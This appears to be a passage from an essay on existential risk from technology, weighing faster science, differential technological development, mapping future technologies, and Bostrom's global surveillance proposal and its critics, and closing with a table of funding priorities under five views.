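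Clancy trusts the superforecasters more. Participants who were better at predicting what others would say tended to give lower extinction risks. The people most worried about AI also gave high odds of a natural catastrophe, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. An earlier group of experts had forecast biological attacks by various groups from 2013 to 2022. Their middle estimates added up to about 2.75 attacks and their lowest to 1.23, and there seems to have been one. This evidence is a reason to discount the experts somewhat, but none of it tests a forecast of extinction. The tournament also took place in 2022, before much of the recent progress in AI.

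Clancy estimates about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the added risk of extinction. He admits that this chance could be enough to decide against faster science if the stakes were large enough, but he declines to do the calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends speeding up science and reducing its dangers as separate goals, each with its own policies. This is sensible when separate policies exist, but it gives less guidance about research that is both useful and dangerous, such as gain-of-function work, which he treats as an exception.

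He also considers a programme that makes science safer as well as faster. If it brings the dangerous period forward by a year, it would have to cut the annual risk during that period by about 2% to avoid adding to the risk of extinction. The period lasts about fifty years on average in his model, so one more year makes it about a fiftieth longer. He estimates that an ordinary year of science reduces deaths from natural causes by only about 0.26%.

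### Changing the order of invention

Differential technological development means trying to speed up protective inventions and delay dangerous ones. Bostrom points out that this can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible. He advises people not to work on bioweapons, cheaper ways to enrich uranium with lasers, or climate technology that would let one person alter the whole planet. He would encourage work on tools for monitoring outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programmes.

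Later writers have made the idea more specific. In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed looking at how technologies affect one another's risks. People can speed up safety features for a dangerous technology, defences against it, or a safer substitute, such as the refrigerants that replaced those damaging the ozone layer. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, called his version "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He favours protections such as clean indoor air and secure software, which ordinary people can use without a central authority deciding whom to trust.

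All of these versions of differential development require some idea of what is dangerous. Bostrom accepts that the approach makes little sense if every discovery is a complete surprise. Tabarrok says that nobody studying early quantum mechanics could have known it might lead to nuclear war. Von Neumann doubted that people could keep useful and harmful techniques apart for long, but Clancy replies that several years of separation could still be valuable if AI is about to change what people can do.

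How well sorting works depends on whether reviewers can tell dangerous inventions from protective ones. Imagine 1,000 inventions that include ten dangers and ten protections. If reviewers delay 90% of the dangers and 5% of everything else, they delay nine dangers, 49 harmless inventions and, on average, half a protection. That could be worthwhile if the dangers are serious. But if nobody has foreseen the dangers, reviewers will delay only 5% of those too, or half a danger on average. The reviews will then slow progress without improving the order in which inventions arrive.

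Choosing protections can be easier than recognising dangers. Better air filters, for example, help against whichever airborne germ comes next. But this answers the objection only for dangers of a familiar general kind. Bostrom also warns that differential development can't solve a lasting problem, such as a weapon that remains cheaper than any defence even at technological maturity. Extra time then helps only if people use it to find another remedy.

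### Mapping possible technologies

To defend his proposal to map possible technologies, Ćirković rejects the assumption that invention is essentially random. New technologies grow out of existing ones through development and testing, so he thinks people can draw a "tech tree" of how they depend on one another, like those in strategy games. Engineers could add unbuilt technologies that known physics allows. He mentions methods for comparing possible technologies that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulations. Researchers have tried these methods in the aerospace industry.

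Ćirković considers the objection that this mapping is too complicated, and replies that people have often been wrong about what is impossible. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. Orville Wright said no aircraft would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concedes that these examples don't show that mapping is possible, but concludes that sceptics have to prove it is impossible. That puts too much of the burden on the sceptics. A funder needs some reason to expect the map to reveal important dangers, and these failed predictions don't provide one, because they would support any ambitious project equally well.

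His own paper contains a better example. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* predicted nuclear war, and Szilard drew inspiration from it for his idea of a nuclear chain reaction. So Wells foresaw the danger that Ord thinks the leading scientists of 1930 would have missed. But the example also suggests that describing a danger may help bring it about. A good survey of ruinous inventions would be useful to anyone who wanted to build such an invention, so somebody would have to decide who could see it.

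The map would also be most reliable close to existing knowledge. It might reveal a dangerous combination of known techniques, but it would be much less useful for dangers that depend on undiscovered physics. Small trials are still worthwhile. For example, researchers could build a map from what people knew in 1970 and check whether it would have identified later dangers better than ordinary experts did.

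### Policing the whole world

Bostrom proposes a more general remedy for dangers that people can't avoid inventing, but he first considers milder measures. Secrecy may fail because somebody else makes the same discovery. Restricting materials doesn't work if they are already everywhere. Punishment can't deter people who don't care what happens to them. Greater altruism would help only a little when many people each do slight harm. If most people would take a damaging action to raise their income by 1%, and better morals raised that threshold to 2%, disaster would still follow whenever the action raised income by more than 2%.

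Nick Bostrom concludes that protection against most kinds of "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would require the preventive policing and global governance that the world now lacks. If one release of a germ could kill billions, the world would need both, because a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

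As an extreme illustration, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers watch when it finds some. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He argues that waiting for a clear threat may not work, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days, whereas building such a system would take years. States have also failed to get rid of nuclear weapons despite decades of obvious danger. A government could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off.

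Bostrom himself warns that a system on standby could become "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who seized control. He also warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might prevent people from ever trying a better one, which would be an existential catastrophe by his own definition if it were permanent. He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve any use of the system, and says a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one during a crisis. He gives no overall verdict, and says his argument is only one reason for stronger policing and governance.

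The size of that reason depends on how likely a black ball is. Suppose surveillance would stop 80% of the catastrophes that black balls would cause. If those catastrophes had a 10% chance of happening this century, surveillance would lower that chance by eight percentage points. It would then reduce existential risk overall only if it raised the chance of permanent tyranny and other existential catastrophes by less than that. If the chance of a black-ball catastrophe were 1%, the limit would be 0.8 percentage points. People who are unsure whether the urn contains a black ball should therefore be much less willing to build such a system.

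Tabarrok concludes that a global surveillance state would probably raise existential risk overall. A country that bans a useful technology by mistake can learn from a neighbour that allows it, but a world government would have no neighbour to learn from. This is a strong objection to giving one authority control over all research. It applies less to an agreement limited to a few weapons, and Tabarrok gives no estimate showing that a surveillance state would add more risk than it would prevent.

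Surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop if it led to totalitarianism, which Ćirković blames for radicalising them. Having more of them would then seem to justify still more surveillance. Ćirković would put more effort into deradicalisation, which might at least give humanity more time.

Bostrom's more modest measures, such as closer monitoring of some laboratories, protect against fewer dangers, but people can judge the results and reverse the policy if it goes wrong.

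### First priorities under each view

The five views overlap in practice, and nearly all of them support monitoring for new diseases. They differ more on where additional money should go, and certain evidence would give people who hold each view reason to change their priorities.

| View | What to fund first | Evidence that should change this |
|---|---|---|
| Danger grows with power and is mostly unseen | Broad protection, the search for hidden dangers, and institutions able to act on warnings | Long, well-funded searches find few large new dangers, or known dangers prove easier to reduce |
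| Risk rises and then falls | Work on the largest risks of the dangerous period, and growth that also speeds up protection | Risk looks likely to stay high for many centuries, or protection stops improving as people get richer |
| Power brings its own protection | Faster research in general, and quicker production and use of antidotes | Somebody finds a cheap means of mass killing with no affordable defence |
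| Artificial intelligence outweighs the unknown | Research on keeping AI under control, and enough time to do it | AI proves reliably controllable, or its discoveries create dangers faster than it helps to fix them |
| The danger lies mainly in society | Backups for critical systems, arms control and accountable institutions | Well-run societies prove no better at containing dangerous technologies than badly run ones |
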